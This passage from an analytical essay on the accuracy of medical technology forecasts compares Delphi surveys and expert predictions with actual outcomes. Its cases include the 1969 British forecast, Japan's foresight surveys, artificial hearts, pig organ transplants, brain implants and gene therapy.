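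Joseph Coates, who assessed new technologies for the US Congress, defended Delphi differently. He thought Sackman had misunderstood its purpose, which was to gather considered judgement on questions that no data can settle, and that its value lay in what participants learned about the problem. That is a fair reason for a government to run a Delphi, but not a reason to trust the dates it produces. Answering Sackman's question about accuracy required checking old forecasts against what had happened, and few people had done so by 1975.

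### The British forecast for 1990

Two medical Delphi surveys appeared in 1969. The American drug company Smith Kline and French published one on the future of medicine. The Office of Health Economics, a British research body founded by the drug industry's trade association, published the other, *Medicines in the 1990s*. Its forecasts are specific enough to score for accuracy.

The office's director, George Teeling Smith, recruited forty contributors, including professors, general practitioners, hospital consultants and drug-company managers. Each wrote forecasts on the subjects they knew, estimating to the nearest five years when significant progress would come, without giving probabilities. The editors merged these into a draft that kept conflicting opinions side by side rather than calculating a median, and sent it to everyone for comment. They then removed about half a dozen forecasts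 that several experts had called technically invalid. They also left out some unusual ideas that individuals raised at this stage because, as the Office of Health Economics explained in the preface, checking them would have taken another round.

The table scores fifteen of the dated forecasts, all of which can be checked against a drug licence, a vaccination programme or the clear absence of what was forecast. Where the contributors gave a range of years, the latest year counts as the forecast.

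| Forecast | Due | What happened | Waiting-time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine rubella vaccination | 1974 | Britain began vaccinating schoolgirls in 1970 | 0.2 |
| Safe and effective mumps vaccine | 1979 | Already licensed in the United States | Below 1 |
| Safe and effective drugs for high blood pressure | 1980 | Already in use | Below 1 |
| Finding out a baby's sex during pregnancy | 1990 | Already possible | Below 1 |
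| Effective antiviral drugs | 1979 | Aciclovir, about 1981 | 1.2 |
| Major advance in treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease | 1975 | Praziquantel, about 1980 | 1.8 |
| Contraceptive pill for use after intercourse | 1975 | Licensed in Britain in 1984 | 2.5 |
| Heart transplants used quite widely | 1975 | About 1985 | 2.7 |
| Vaccine to protect infants from respiratory syncytial virus | 1979 | 2023, given to the mother | 5.4 |
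| Ageing delayed and partly reversed | 1990 | Not yet | At least 2.7 |
| 90% of neurological disorders controlled | 1990 | Not yet | At least 2.7 |
| Male contraceptive pill | 1975 | Not yet | At least 9.5 |
| Immunisation against pregnancy | 1975 | Not yet | At least 9.5 |
| Diabetes completely controlled by tablets | 1975 | Not yet | At least 9.5 |
| Measles eradicated | 1974 | Not yet, worldwide | At least 11.4 |

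Four of the fifteen items arrived on time, and three of those already existed in some form when the contributors wrote. The median item took, or will take, about 2.7 times as long as forecast. That probably overstates the panel's error, because bold forecasts are easier to check than modest ones. The contributors were also broadly right to expect steady small improvements in antihistamines and surgery, but such improvements have no single arrival date.

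They were better at predicting what would not happen. They correctly expected neither routine "molecular engineering" of genes by 1990 nor much improvement in treating established damage to the brain and spinal cord. On cancer, the editors printed two opinions. The cautious group foresaw several separate drugs, earlier diagnosis and better combinations of surgery, radiotherapy and medicine. The optimists thought doctors would be able to control 70% of cancers by 1990. Printing both was honest, but it meant the forecast as a whole could hardly be wrong about cancer, and readers in 1969 could not tell which group to believe.

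The panel also missed an important drug that one of its members was well placed to know about. Smith Kline and French had been looking in its British laboratories since 1964 for a drug to reduce stomach acid, and it launched cimetidine for ulcers in 1976. The company's British managing director, G. E. Paget, was among the forty contributors. The checklist had no heading for diseases of the digestive system, and it mentioned ulcers only in a prediction that surgeons would stop removing the stomach and instead operate on the nerves and blood supply. Commercial secrecy may be part of the reason. Paget later remarked that companies guard their most promising research closely, which is a problem for any survey that relies on their staff.

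Paget returned to forecasting in 1978, at a symposium published the following year as *Medicines for the year 2000* (Teeling Smith, 1979). He had planned a small Delphi survey, but too few people answered, and one friend returned the form blank, calling it "phoney nonsense". Paget gave his own forecasts instead, several of which were unfulfilled forecasts from 1969 with later dates. He confidently expected a morning-after contraceptive by 2000, thought a male contraceptive quite likely, and hoped for a vaccine against respiratory syncytial virus. He had become more pessimistic about schistosomiasis and doubted that even 22 years would be enough to find an effective treatment, but praziquantel, a drug that treats it, was on sale within about two years.

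Paget had a better argument for why such dates should be predictable. Developing a drug from scratch took ten to fourteen years, so the drugs that would matter in 2000 had to come from research under way in 1978 or starting within a few years. That sets a minimum wait for anything not yet in a laboratory, but no maximum, and nearly all of the 1969 panel's errors were underestimates of the wait. Its contributors predicted four new kinds of contraception by 1975, which allowed six years for work that the industry itself estimated would take more than ten.

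Teeling Smith's own forecast for cancer also changed. In February 1983, *The Needs of the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers from Their Medical Departments* (Teeling Smith 1983) listed the cancers among the diseases that medicine would probably control by the 1990s. Four months later, *The Future for Pharmaceuticals* (Teeling Smith 1983) said that cancer might be "a scourge from the past" by the 21st century. The second booklet also argued that British governments should treat drug companies well, and its foreword warned how much progress was at risk if they did not, so Teeling Smith had a reason to promise a lot.

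Kreling (1977), in *Should we trust the oracle?*, asked contributors to a 1969 Delphi to judge their predictions with eight years' hindsight. The forecasts looked over-optimistic, and many contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project. Kreling's abstract identifies the survey only by its year. It could be the British forecast, the Smith Kline and French one, or a Delphi on another subject, so the result can't be counted against either of those two in particular. It does show that forecasters don't always judge their own predictions generously, though some of RAND's 2018 judges may have done so.

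### What Japan's 70% counts

Japan's surveys are much larger than any of these, and the government has repeated them with the same basic design. The first five ran between 1971 and 1992, and in each one 1,316 to 2,482 experts answered questions on 644 to 1,149 topics. Each survey was a two-round Delphi, and the published date for each topic is the median. In 2009, twelve expert panels went back over all five surveys and marked each topic "fully realized", "partially realized" or "not realized" (Yokoo 2011, *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*).

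About 70% of the topics fell into the first two groups. Health, medicine and life science were among the fields with relatively high rates, along with the environment and security, while transport and energy did badly. The assessors gave technical problems as the reason for more than 75% of the unrealised medical topics. Refusals, licences and payment decisions took up much of the catheter valve's history, but many of the Japanese topics asked when a treatment would be developed, and a treatment that doesn't work never reaches the stage where an insurer can delay it. One exception was the experts' 1992 forecast that Japanese organ transplants would approach European and American levels by 2001, which the assessors said failed because of social problems.

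The 70% realisation rate does not account for timing, so a topic that experts expected in 1985 counts the same whether it arrived in 1985 or 2008. Yokoo says the assessors did not compare forecast and actual years because the year of realisation was sometimes hard to determine. The share of fully realised topics rises as the years pass, but roughly 30% stay unrealised, which suggests that some topics were never going to happen or stopped mattering.

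A fairer comparison looks at each survey after the same interval. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* charts the position about twenty years after each one:

| Survey | Assessed | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised | Topics with near dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% | 24.2% |
| Second (1977) | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% | 31.7% |
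| Third (1982) | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% | 26.8% |
| Fourth (1987) | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% | 13.0% |
| Fifth (1992) | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 1.7% |

The share of topics fully realised fell with every survey, from 28% to 10%. The last column suggests that the organisers were asking harder questions, rather than that Japanese experts were getting worse at forecasting. Almost a quarter of the topics in the first survey had dates in the near future, and by the fifth survey hardly any did. The institute also found that topics about widespread use rose from 19% to 27%. Assessors find these hard to judge and often mark them as partly realised.

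The fifth survey's success rate after twenty years was 68%, but partial successes made up 58 of those 68 percentage points. Yokoo's definition of partial success covers topics whose contents had only partly come true and topics that had come true from some points of view but not others. A reader who wanted to know whether a treatment was in use would probably count many of these as failures. Counting partial successes at half weight lowers the rate to 39%.

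A later review, the Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022), took more care over evidence. Researchers first looked for press releases, news reports and similar proof that each technology existed. They then sent the unclear cases to a network of experts and had experienced forecasters make the final decisions. The review covered 1,596 topics, of which 1,449 came from the sixth and seventh surveys and 147 were topics from the fifth survey that the 2009 panels had marked as unrealised. The share judged fully or partly realised was again about 70%.

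Public evidence and expert opinion led the two reviews to similar totals, which is reassuring about the judging. The agreement also shows that Japanese experts were good at choosing subjects that would matter, in medicine as elsewhere. But the second review has the same limits as the first. Its summary does not compare the results with the forecast dates or report how well a simple rule would have done. Someone who listed the obvious goals of medicine in 1992, without dates, might also have seen a large share of them at least partly achieved thirty years later.

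### The cancer date that kept moving

The Japanese surveys asked about preventing metastasis, the spread of cancer from where it began, often enough to show what the realisation rate leaves out. Metastasis causes most cancer deaths. From 1977 onwards, the experts repeatedly predicted when it would be preventable. Some surveys asked two groups, one in medicine and one in life science, and so have two dates.

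| Survey | What the experts dated | Forecast | Years ahead | Ratio if still missing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Techniques in practical use | 1993 | 16 | 3.1 |
| 1982 | Effective measures developed | 1999 and 2003 | 17 and 21 | 2.6 and 2.1 |
| 1987 | Effective measures developed | 2002 and 2005 | 15 and 18 | 2.6 and 2.2 |
| 1992 | Effective measures in practical use | 2007 and 2011 | 15 and 19 | 2.3 and 1.8 |
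| 2009 | Preventive drug developed | 2023 | 14 | 1.2 |

This is a receding date, one that moves later each time the survey is repeated. In 1977, respondents expected the goal to be reached in 16 years, by 1993. In 1992, they expected it to take another 15 or 19 years. The 2009 respondents expected general clinical use to follow by 2032, almost four decades after the date first forecast.

The wait hardly changed, and there are two ordinary explanations. The first is the survey's format. The survey covered a thirty-year window, and Yokoo notes that forecasts normally fall 15 to 20 years ahead. Someone with no clear idea of a date may choose the middle of the window, and do the same five years later.

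The other explanation is that a forecast date can recede even when the experts make no mistake. Suppose a breakthrough has the same chance of happening every year, with a 50% probability of arriving within 16 years. If it hasn't arrived after 16 years, the correct forecast is another 16 years. The probability of still waiting after 32 years is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, so even perfectly calibrated experts would see the date recede for that long on about one in four such topics. The Japanese surveys covered hundreds of topics, so there must be many like this, and Yokoo chose the metastasis item as an example of failure. The item therefore can't show that the experts were generally too optimistic, but it does show that a forecast of "16 years" doesn't necessarily shrink by a year with each year that passes.

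The item's wording is also ambiguous. Yokoo's assessors marked it as unrealised in 2009. In 2018 the FDA approved apalutamide for some men with prostate cancer because it delayed metastasis, typically by about two years in the trial. On a generous reading, that could count as an effective measure against metastasis in practical use, which would give the 1977 forecast a ratio of 2.6, but a strict judge would require a treatment that prevents spread in many cancers and would still mark the item as unrealised.

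The HIV vaccine is a clearer case. The 1992 respondents expected one by 2003, and the 2009 assessors marked it as unrealised for technical reasons. A trial in Thailand had recently reported that a vaccine cut infections by about 31%, so a more lenient panel might have called this a partial success. No country has licensed an HIV vaccine since, so the wait has been at least 3.1 times as long as forecast.

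Forecast dates can also move later while the technology advances. In 1971 the experts expected that by 1986 Japan would have a national emergency network able to take patients quickly to the right hospital. In 1977 they moved the date to 1990, and in 1982 they forecast a more ambitious system for 1997. Japan built most of this, and Yokoo lists it among the successes. The date moved partly because the organisers described a more demanding system each time, so anyone tracking a date across surveys has to check that the question stayed the same.

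### Topics that arrived early

Life-science experts also often forecast dates that were too late. In the fifth survey, they dated 46 topics later than 2010, nearly half of the field's topics. By the end of 2009, 29 of these (63%) had come true at least in part, according to the assessors. In energy and space, which also had many topics with distant dates, only one or two came true early. Yokoo thinks the life scientists relied on a stereotype that anything difficult must take a long time, and that Delphi is poorly suited to fields that advance in jumps.

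This argument has some merit, but the 29 successes are weaker than they look. Yokoo names thirteen topics from all fields that came true more than five years early, nine of them in life science or medicine, and the assessors had marked every one as only partly realised. The nine include direct links between brain and computer, artificial sight, gene therapy for many inherited diseases, and explaining how individuals age and using the knowledge in treatment. The experts had expected the last of these in 2018, and many biologists in 2009 would have doubted that it was already partly done.

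The choice of topics also affects how accurate the experts seem. A forecast for 2015 checked in 2009 can turn out to be early or still pending, but it can't yet be late. The metastasis and HIV forecasts, for 2007 and 2003, were already due by then, and both were late. Experts will therefore always seem too cautious if one looks only at the long-dated forecasts, and too hopeful if one looks only at overdue topics. The published assessments do not give the actual year for every life-science topic in the survey, which one would need to tell which error was more common.

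The cloning of a sheep is the clearest example of a forecast that was too late, because the event has a definite date. In the sixth survey, the experts expected livestock to be cloned from ordinary body cells in 2015. They answered just before February 1997, when Scottish researchers announced that they had done it with Dolly, then seven months old. The 1971 experts came closer despite answering decades earlier, giving 2000 for a similar technique in laboratory animals. Yokoo blames the median, which hides the opinion of a far-sighted minority. That is true of Dolly, but the median also hid the opinion of those who expected a cure for metastasis by 1985, and nobody looking at the answers in 1996 could have known which minority would be right.

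## Implants and artificial organs

Forecasters have predicted dates for artificial organs since the first Delphi surveys, and most of those dates have passed. Forecasts about devices are easier to check than forecasts about a treatment for metastasis, because each device has an identifiable first patient. But a first patient is little evidence that a device will reach ordinary care. Many of the devices below were first used in a patient close to the forecast date, and some much earlier, but only one is now in ordinary use.

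### The forecasts and their dates

Some of the forecast dates come from RAND's 1964 panels and Japan's 1992 survey. Many others come from a catalogue in *Study to Determine the Evolution of Advances in Medical Technology* (Gordon, Mason and Truitt, 1980), compiled for the US Coast Guard. The catalogue labels each forecast by method, but the labels are unreliable. Several entries marked as Delphi consensus come from a 1977 magazine feature and each name only one person. Jacob Kline, for example, expected implantable artificial hearts, kidneys, pancreases, livers and bladders to be in clinical use by 1990. The table below counts him as a single expert. It does the same for Jerrold Maxmen, a psychiatrist who forecast dates for dozens of technologies in a 1976 book.

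A real Delphi survey, run in 1977 for the US National Science Foundation, probably used 2000 as the end of its forecasting period and not as an estimate for each item. Gordon and colleagues list that year for many of its items, including more than a dozen ways of controlling ageing. One item, an artificial "heart or blood vessel", can't be scored because surgeons had been implanting woven artificial arteries since the 1950s. The item on artificial glands is usable.

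Two more forecasts come from a 1978 magazine article on bionics. The catalogue describes them as the consensus of a face-to-face meeting and credits one to the Veterans Administration, but doesn't give the number of participants. Another forecast, in the Institute of Medicine's *The Artificial Heart* (1991), looked only one year ahead.

In the table, "first patient" means the first person in whom the device did the job described, even in a trial. "Ordinary use" means doctors in one country gave the device to at least 1,000 new patients in a year, outside trials. A dash means the forecast was clearly about the other event, and "at least" marks a wait that had not ended by 2026.

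| Device | Forecaster | Kind of forecast | Made | For | What happened by 2026 | Ratio, first patient | Ratio, ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total artificial heart tested in a person | US artificial heart programme | Programme target | 1964 | 1970 | Temporary implant in 1969 | 0.8 | – |
| Implanted artificial organs | RAND science panel | Survey | 1964 | 1982 | First heart meant to be permanent, 1982 | 1.0 | At least 3.4 |
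| Artificial heart implanted | Maxmen | Single expert | 1976 | 1985 | Same | 0.7 | At least 5.6 |
| Implanted heart, kidneys, pancreas, liver and bladder in clinical use | Kline | Single expert | 1977 | 1990 | Not in ordinary use | – | At least 3.8 |
| Replacement hearts, mechanical or pig, commonplace | Flower, Dreifus and colleagues | Journal article | 2000 | 2009 | Neither kind is | – | At least 2.9 |
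| Fully implanted heart-assist pump | Institute of Medicine | Committee report | 1991 | 1992 | First patient in 1999, later abandoned | 8.0 | – |
| Organs from specially bred animals | Maxmen | Single expert | 1976 | 2015 | First gene-edited pig heart in 2022 | 1.2 | At least 1.3 |
| Artificial gland | National Science Foundation Delphi | Survey | 1977 | 2000 | Automated insulin delivery tested in 2006, sold from 2017 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
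| Camera and electronics that let blind people see | 1978 meeting | Panel | 1978 | 1995 | Retinal implant in 2002 | 1.4 | At least 2.8 |
| Artificial eyesight | Japan's fifth survey | Survey | 1992 | 2019 | Same | 0.4 | At least 1.3 |
| Electrical bridge over damaged nerves | 1978 meeting | Panel | 1978 | 1993 | First patient in 2014 | 2.4 | At least 3.2 |
| Direct brain–computer interface | Japan's fifth survey | Survey | 1992 | 2020 | First patient in 1998 | 0.2 | At least 1.2 |
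| Brain–computer link that extends intelligence | RAND science panel | Survey | 1964 | 2020 | Not yet | At least 1.1 | At least 1.1 |
| Same | RAND automation panel | Survey | 1964 | 2010 | Not yet | At least 1.3 | At least 1.3 |
| Same | Maxmen | Single expert | 1976 | 2015 | Not yet | At least 1.3 | At least 1.3 |

The median ratio for a first patient is 1.3, a modest error for forecasts that mostly looked ten to thirty years ahead. The ratios in the last column are much worse, partly because every forecast date has passed, so any device still missing must score above 1. The choice of devices also makes the forecasters look bad because it leaves out pacemakers, which were already in use in 1964 and so didn't have to be forecast in these sources.

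### Replacing the heart

When the American artificial heart programme started in 1964, its goal was to test a total artificial heart in a person by Valentine's Day 1970, according to the encyclopedia article *Artificial Hearts and Cardiac Assist Devices*. CBS News describes the goal as designing such a heart by 1970, which would have been easier.

According to the Institute of Medicine's *A Chronology of the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute Artificial Heart*, government advisers thought the problems of building an artificial heart were largely engineering ones that the country could manage as it was managing the space programme. James Shannon, director of the National Institutes of Health, disagreed, writing in 1966 that replacing the whole heart was not yet feasible and that concentrating money on it would hold back other approaches to heart disease. In 1967 he persuaded Congress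 to accept a cheaper programme.

The target was arguably met in April 1969, when Denton Cooley, a surgeon in Houston, kept a patient alive on an artificial heart for 64 hours while waiting for a donor heart. The patient died 32 hours after the transplant. Counting this operation gives a ratio of actual to forecast time of 0.8. But the programme's goal was a permanent heart with its own implanted power source. Surgeons implanted the AbioCor, the first heart to work without tubes or wires through the skin, in July 2001, which gives a ratio of 6.2. Science News reported in 1965 that an artificial heart could be in a human chest within five years. Its later review of that report counted 1982 as the first implant, which gives a ratio of 3.4, while counting Cooley's operation gives 0.8.

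RAND's science panel gave 1982 as its median date for implanted artificial organs. That year, William DeVries implanted the Jarvik-7, the first artificial heart meant to be permanent, in Barney Clark, who lived for 112 days attached to a 400-pound air compressor. But Gordon and Helmer had expected such organs to be common practice by 1984, and by the end of 1985 only five people had received a permanent Jarvik-7.

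On a generous reading, the 1984 forecast could be counted as correct, because the FDA approved a cochlear implant that year. The device is an electronic substitute for part of the inner ear, and surgeons have since implanted more than a million worldwide. But the panellists probably had larger organs in mind, since their last questionnaire listed plastic tubes, heart valves and pacemakers as already in use and gave whole organs a separate date.

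The expected wait for an artificial heart barely shrank for decades. The programme's 1964 target was six years away. In 1972 The Harvard Crimson's *Medical School Team Successfully Implants Nuclear Powered*, a report on a heart-assist system tested in a calf, carried the heading "Ready in a Decade". Maxmen predicted a wait of nine years in 1976, Kline thirteen in 1977, and Flower and colleagues nine in 2000. The devices did improve over this period. Gerson Rosenberg, a bioengineer, reported in 1990 that animals with artificial hearts were surviving for nearly a year, compared with about two weeks in the 1970s. But a permanent heart has to run for many years, so even after rapid progress the devices were far from able to replace a human heart.

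A federal task force had identified the main obstacles in 1969. Blood clotted on the available materials, wires and hoses through the skin let in potentially fatal infections, and an implantable power source was years away. Some engineers hoped to use plutonium, but in 1973 another panel strongly advised against nuclear power, and research on it stopped the next year. Lubeck and Bunker (1982), in *The Artificial Heart*, a case study for Congress, concluded that after 15 years and more than $180 million of federal money the implantable heart was still "a distant goal". Even without Shannon's cuts, the programme would probably have missed its target of a permanent heart by 1970, since clots and infections were still harming patients in the 1980s, after far more spending.

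Politics also sustained the forecast. In May 1988 Claude Lenfant, who ran the federal heart institute, announced that he would stop funding the total artificial heart. He wanted the money for assist pumps, and reports of complications in Jarvik-7 patients had influenced him. Senators Orrin Hatch of Utah and Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts, whose states each had one of the four contractors, successfully pressed to have the funding restored.

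The artificial heart did find a use as a stopgap. By April 1989 surgeons had used the Jarvik-7 in 92 patients who were waiting for a transplant. Of these, 63 received a donor heart and 35 survived. MPO, a trade magazine, later reported that the Jarvik-7's descendant, the SynCardia heart, had been implanted more than 1,700 times and that one patient had lived with it for nearly four years. Regulators had approved it only for people awaiting a transplant.

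Human donor hearts remained better replacements than artificial ones. Ben McCallister, a cardiologist, forecast in 1977 that engineers might develop artificial hearts by 2001 but that progress in transplants would make them less important. His forecast was closer to the outcome than any of the surveys, although at least one of the hundreds of forecasts in the catalogue was likely to be right. According to Shekelle and Goldman, Flower and colleagues expected heart replacement to be the most common open-chest operation by 2024, but American surgeons transplanted about 4,500 hearts that year and performed well over 100,000 coronary bypasses.

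### Pumps that help the heart

The 1969 task force had also recommended something less ambitious, the left ventricular assist device (LVAD), which leaves the heart in place and helps its main pumping chamber push blood around the body. It has only one chamber's work to do, and if it stops, the patient's own heart may keep some blood moving. The Associated Press (2019) credits the approach to Michael DeBakey, a Houston surgeon who turned to it after abandoning the total artificial heart.

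In 1978 surgeons first used a heart-assist pump to keep a patient alive until a transplant. The trial that established permanent use, published in 2001, had 129 patients too ill for a transplant. After a year, 52% of those with a pump were alive, compared with 25% of those on drugs alone. The FDA approved the pump for permanent use in 2002, and Medicare began paying for this in 2003. These early pumps were bulky and wore out. Smaller ones with a spinning rotor replaced them from about 2010, and American surgeons now implant roughly 2,500 to 3,000 a year.

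In 1991 planners estimated that 35,000 to 75,000 Americans a year would be candidates for an effective wearable heart pump. They were estimating need, not forecasting use, but actual use has still been far lower. Strokes, bleeding and infections have limited the pump's appeal, and drugs for heart failure have improved.

Forecasts can be wrong even over a short horizon. In 1991, the Institute of Medicine forecast that the first patient would receive a fully implanted long-term heart pump in 1992, and contractors were already building devices for trials. A German team implanted the first such pump, the LionHeart, in October 1999. It charged through the skin without a cable, but the manufacturer later abandoned it. Assist pumps on sale today still draw their power through a cable in the abdomen, which is a common source of infection.

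### Organs from pigs

Maxmen thought that by 2015 surgeons would be replacing human organs with organs from specially bred animals. Norman Shumway, a pioneer of heart transplants, reportedly joked that animal transplants would always be the future of the field.

The main barrier to transplanting pig organs into people was rejection. Pig cells carry a sugar that human antibodies attack, which can destroy an untreated organ within hours. In 1997 researchers found that viruses built into pig DNA could infect human cells in the laboratory, which led American regulators to halt trials until they had better tests. Several companies left the field. Scientists bred the first pigs without the sugar in the early 2000s, and later used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to change many genes at once.

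In January 2022 surgeons in Maryland gave a gene-edited pig heart to David Bennett, who lived for two months. A second patient lived for about six weeks. Bennett's operation came seven years after Maxmen's date and was still an experiment on a single patient. It also came a week after the end of 2021, the limit of the 2001 RAND panel's forecast, which gave pig hearts a 1–3% chance.

Surgeons have since concentrated on kidneys, because a patient whose pig kidney fails can go back to dialysis. In Boston in March 2024, Richard Slayman became the first living patient to receive a pig kidney. He died less than two months later, although his hospital found no sign that the transplant was the cause. Towana Looney's pig kidney worked for 130 days. Tim Andrews's worked for 271 days, then a record, before doctors removed it in October 2025.

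These operations relied on special permission for individual patients. In 2025 the FDA allowed two companies to begin formal trials. United Therapeutics planned to start with six patients and expand to as many as fifty, and eGenesis planned for 33. The first transplant in the United Therapeutics trial took place later that year. Even if both trials enroll fully, they would treat fewer than a hundred people, while about 90,000 Americans are waiting for a kidney. Maxmen's ratio for ordinary use will therefore keep rising for several years.

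### Automated insulin delivery

In type 1 diabetes the pancreas stops making insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. Patients inject it or wear a pump, and too large a dose can make them unconscious. An "artificial pancreas" automates the dosing with a sensor that measures glucose, a program that calculates the dose and a pump that delivers it.

In 1977, when the National Science Foundation's experts forecast artificial glands by 2000, hospitals already had a bedside machine that did the work of a gland, drawing blood continuously. The remaining task must have looked like making it smaller, but nobody had a small sensor that worked reliably under the skin. Gordon and colleagues list a 1976 forecast that by 1990 people with diabetes or heart disease would carry monitors, linked to computers, that warned of changes in the body. Glucose sensors with alarms reached patients in about 2005,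 so the wait was about 2.1 times as long as forecast.

Progress was quick once the sensor existed. A study published in 2006 tested automatic insulin dosing with a wearable sensor and pump in ten people, and the FDA approved the first commercial system in September 2016. Some patients built their own systems before then, using instructions that a group called OpenAPS published from 2015 for linking existing sensors and pumps with home-made software. Hundreds of thousands of people now use commercial systems.

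These systems sit outside the body, and most still need the wearer to enter meals. Kline's implanted pancreas is not part of ordinary care, and few patients need it, because an external system is easier to replace and less dangerous when it fails. If a sensor comes loose, an alarm sounds and the patient can go back to manual dosing, whereas an artificial heart has to keep working.

Patients also had to wait for funding. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service on what to fund, recommended the systems in December 2023, seven years after the American approval. The health service planned to introduce them over five years because of the cost and the need to train staff.

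### Artificial sight and brain–computer interfaces

Respondents to Japan's 1992 survey expected electronics connected to nerve or brain cells to give blind people artificial sight by 2019, and a direct interface between brain and computer by 2020. Yokoo lists both as partly realised by the end of 2009, more than five years early.

That verdict was fair for sight. Starting in 2002, Second Sight, an American company, put electrodes on the retinas of six blind people and linked the electrodes to a camera mounted on glasses. By 2009 it was testing a better version, the Argus II, in 30 people, but the device was not yet on sale. Most of the 30 could locate a bright shape on a screen, and a few could read large letters.

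The Argus II retinal implant went on sale in Europe in 2011 and in the United States in 2013, at about $150,000. Around 350 people received one. It had only 60 electrodes, suited people with a rare inherited disease, and competed with canes, guide dogs and talking phones. Its maker, Second Sight, stopped producing it in 2019, the year the Japanese experts had forecast for artificial sight. The company nearly went out of business in 2020, leaving users with no reliable way to get repairs. By a strict standard, artificial sight was therefore less available in 2020 than in 2015.

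A newer retinal implant, PRIMA, has done better in people who lost their central vision to age-related disease. In a trial published in 2025, 32 of 38 patients completed a year, and 26 of those could read at least two more lines on an eye chart.

The verdict of "partly realised" for brain interfaces is harder to defend, because it averages two different answers. The survey topic said only that such an interface "will be developed". In 1998 Johnny Ray, who was paralysed after a stroke, learned to move a cursor with an electrode in his brain. In 2004 Matthew Nagle, paralysed by a knife wound, used a larger implant called BrainGate to open email and play a simple computer game. The topic was therefore fully realised by 2009 as a statement about capability, but not at all as a statement about care, since only a handful of people had ever had such an implant, all of them in research.

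The technology has since improved a great deal. In 2024 researchers in California reported that a man with motor neurone disease could produce sentences through a brain implant with about 97% of the words correct. Access has changed less, and an American with paralysis still has to join a trial, such as those run by Neuralink and Synchron, to get an implant of this kind.

Of these sources, the 1978 meeting comes closest to a survey of implant specialists. Its experts predicted earlier dates than the Japanese forecasts did, and their dates were less accurate. They thought electrical bridges over damaged parts of the nervous system would be possible by 1993. In 2014 Ian Burkhart, who was paralysed by a diving accident, received a brain implant in Ohio that sent signals to electrodes on his forearm, allowing him to move his hand in the laboratory. Perhaps people working on a device expect it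 sooner than others do, as Tichy found in the German and Austrian surveys, but one meeting of unknown size is weak evidence.

RAND's 1964 panels forecast when a link between brain and computer would extend human intelligence. The middle half of the science panel's answers ran from 1990 to never, and the automation panel's from 1985 to 2600. Gordon and Helmer suspected that panellists were interpreting the question in different ways. The answers varied so widely that the medians, 2020 for the science panel and 2010 for the automation panel, would be almost uninformative even if a device had arrived on time. Every brain implant so far has been designed to restore a lost ability or treat an illness.

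Brain interfaces have stayed in trials for several reasons. Scar tissue can weaken the signal from electrodes in the brain, and early implants connected to the computer through a socket in the skull that could let in infection. The trials have been too small to provide much evidence about rare complications. The company behind BrainGate ran short of money around 2009, before it had anything to sell. Many paralysed people can also type by looking at letters on a screen while a camera follows their eyes, so an implant has to work considerably better than that to justify brain surgery.

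## Gene therapy

Gene therapy has become an ordinary licensed medicine, unlike the artificial heart and the brain implant. Regulators have approved gene therapies for 18 inherited diseases since 2012, but for some of those diseases hardly anyone has received one. Forecasts of when gene therapy would work have been more accurate than forecasts of how much doctors would use it.

Gene therapy treats disease by adding, replacing or editing genes in a patient's cells. The new DNA usually travels in a vector, most often a virus altered so that it doesn't cause its usual illness. Doctors either put the vector straight into the body or remove some of the patient's cells, have a laboratory modify them, and return them.

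### From the first trial to the first approvals

In September 1990 doctors at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began the first approved trial of gene therapy. They took white blood cells from Ashanthi DeSilva, a four-year-old with an inherited immune deficiency, added a working copy of the gene she lacked, and returned the cells to her. She did well, but she also kept taking an enzyme drug for the same disease, so nobody could tell how much the new gene had helped.

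W. French Anderson, who led the trial, was predicting by the mid-1990s that doctors would use gene therapy regularly within about twenty years. Around 2015, Europe had one approved gene therapy for an inherited disease and the United States had none. Anderson was one enthusiast with a career invested in the field, so his forecast is not evidence about surveys. Other scientists were more doubtful. In December 1995 a panel reviewing the field for the NIH concluded that no trial had yet clearly shown a benefit and that researchers had oversold their results. It advised them to return to basic research on vectors.

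Expectations fell sharply in September 1999, when Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of an inherited liver disorder, died four days after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania infused a viral vector into his liver. His immune system had reacted violently to the virus. Investigators found that the team had broken its own safety rules, and the FDA halted trials at the university's gene therapy institute. In April 2000 a French team reported the first clear success, in infants born without a working immune system. Some of them later developed leukaemia because the vector had inserted itself beside a gene that drives cancer. An expert would probably have forecast an earlier date for gene therapy in 1998 than in 2003.

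China approved a gene therapy for head and neck cancer in 2003. The first Western approval for an inherited disease was Glybera, which the European Union licensed in 2012 for a rare disorder of fat metabolism. Glybera cost about €1 million, one patient received it outside a trial, and the maker let the licence lapse in 2017. Europe approved a gene therapy for DeSilva's disease in 2016, almost 26 years after her treatment. The FDA approved its first gene therapy for an inherited disease, a form of blindness, in December 2017.

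### Japan's 1992 forecast under three criteria

Japan's fifth survey took place two years after DeSilva's treatment. Its respondents gave a median date of 2016 for when gene therapy "will become practically applicable to many gene-defect diseases". Yokoo lists this topic as partly realised by the end of 2009, more than five years early.

At the end of 2009 no regulator had approved a gene therapy for any inherited disease. Doctors had treated about thirty children with two immune deficiencies, most of them successfully, and small trials had improved the sight of a few people with inherited blindness. The assessors could fairly say that gene therapy worked in several diseases. But "practically applicable" suggests more than that, and the verdict depends a good deal on how the scorer defines the phrase.

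A disease counts in the table once a regulator anywhere has approved a gene therapy for it. In the table, "several" means five diseases and "many" means twenty, because the survey gave no number for "many". The forecast wait was 24 years.

| Criterion | End of 2009 | End of 2016 | December 2026 | First met | Waiting-time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first approval anywhere | No | Yes | Yes | 2012 | 0.8 |
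| Several diseases (five) | No | No, 2 | Yes | 2019 | 1.1 |
| Many diseases (twenty) | No | No, 2 | No, 18 | Not yet | At least 1.4 |

None of the three criteria was met early enough to justify listing the forecast as five years ahead of schedule, and only the most generous had been met by the forecast year, 2016. Approvals then came faster, and regulators had approved gene therapies for ten diseases by the end of 2022 and thirteen by the end of 2023. Taking "many" to mean ten diseases is as defensible as taking it to mean twenty, and gives a ratio of 1.25.

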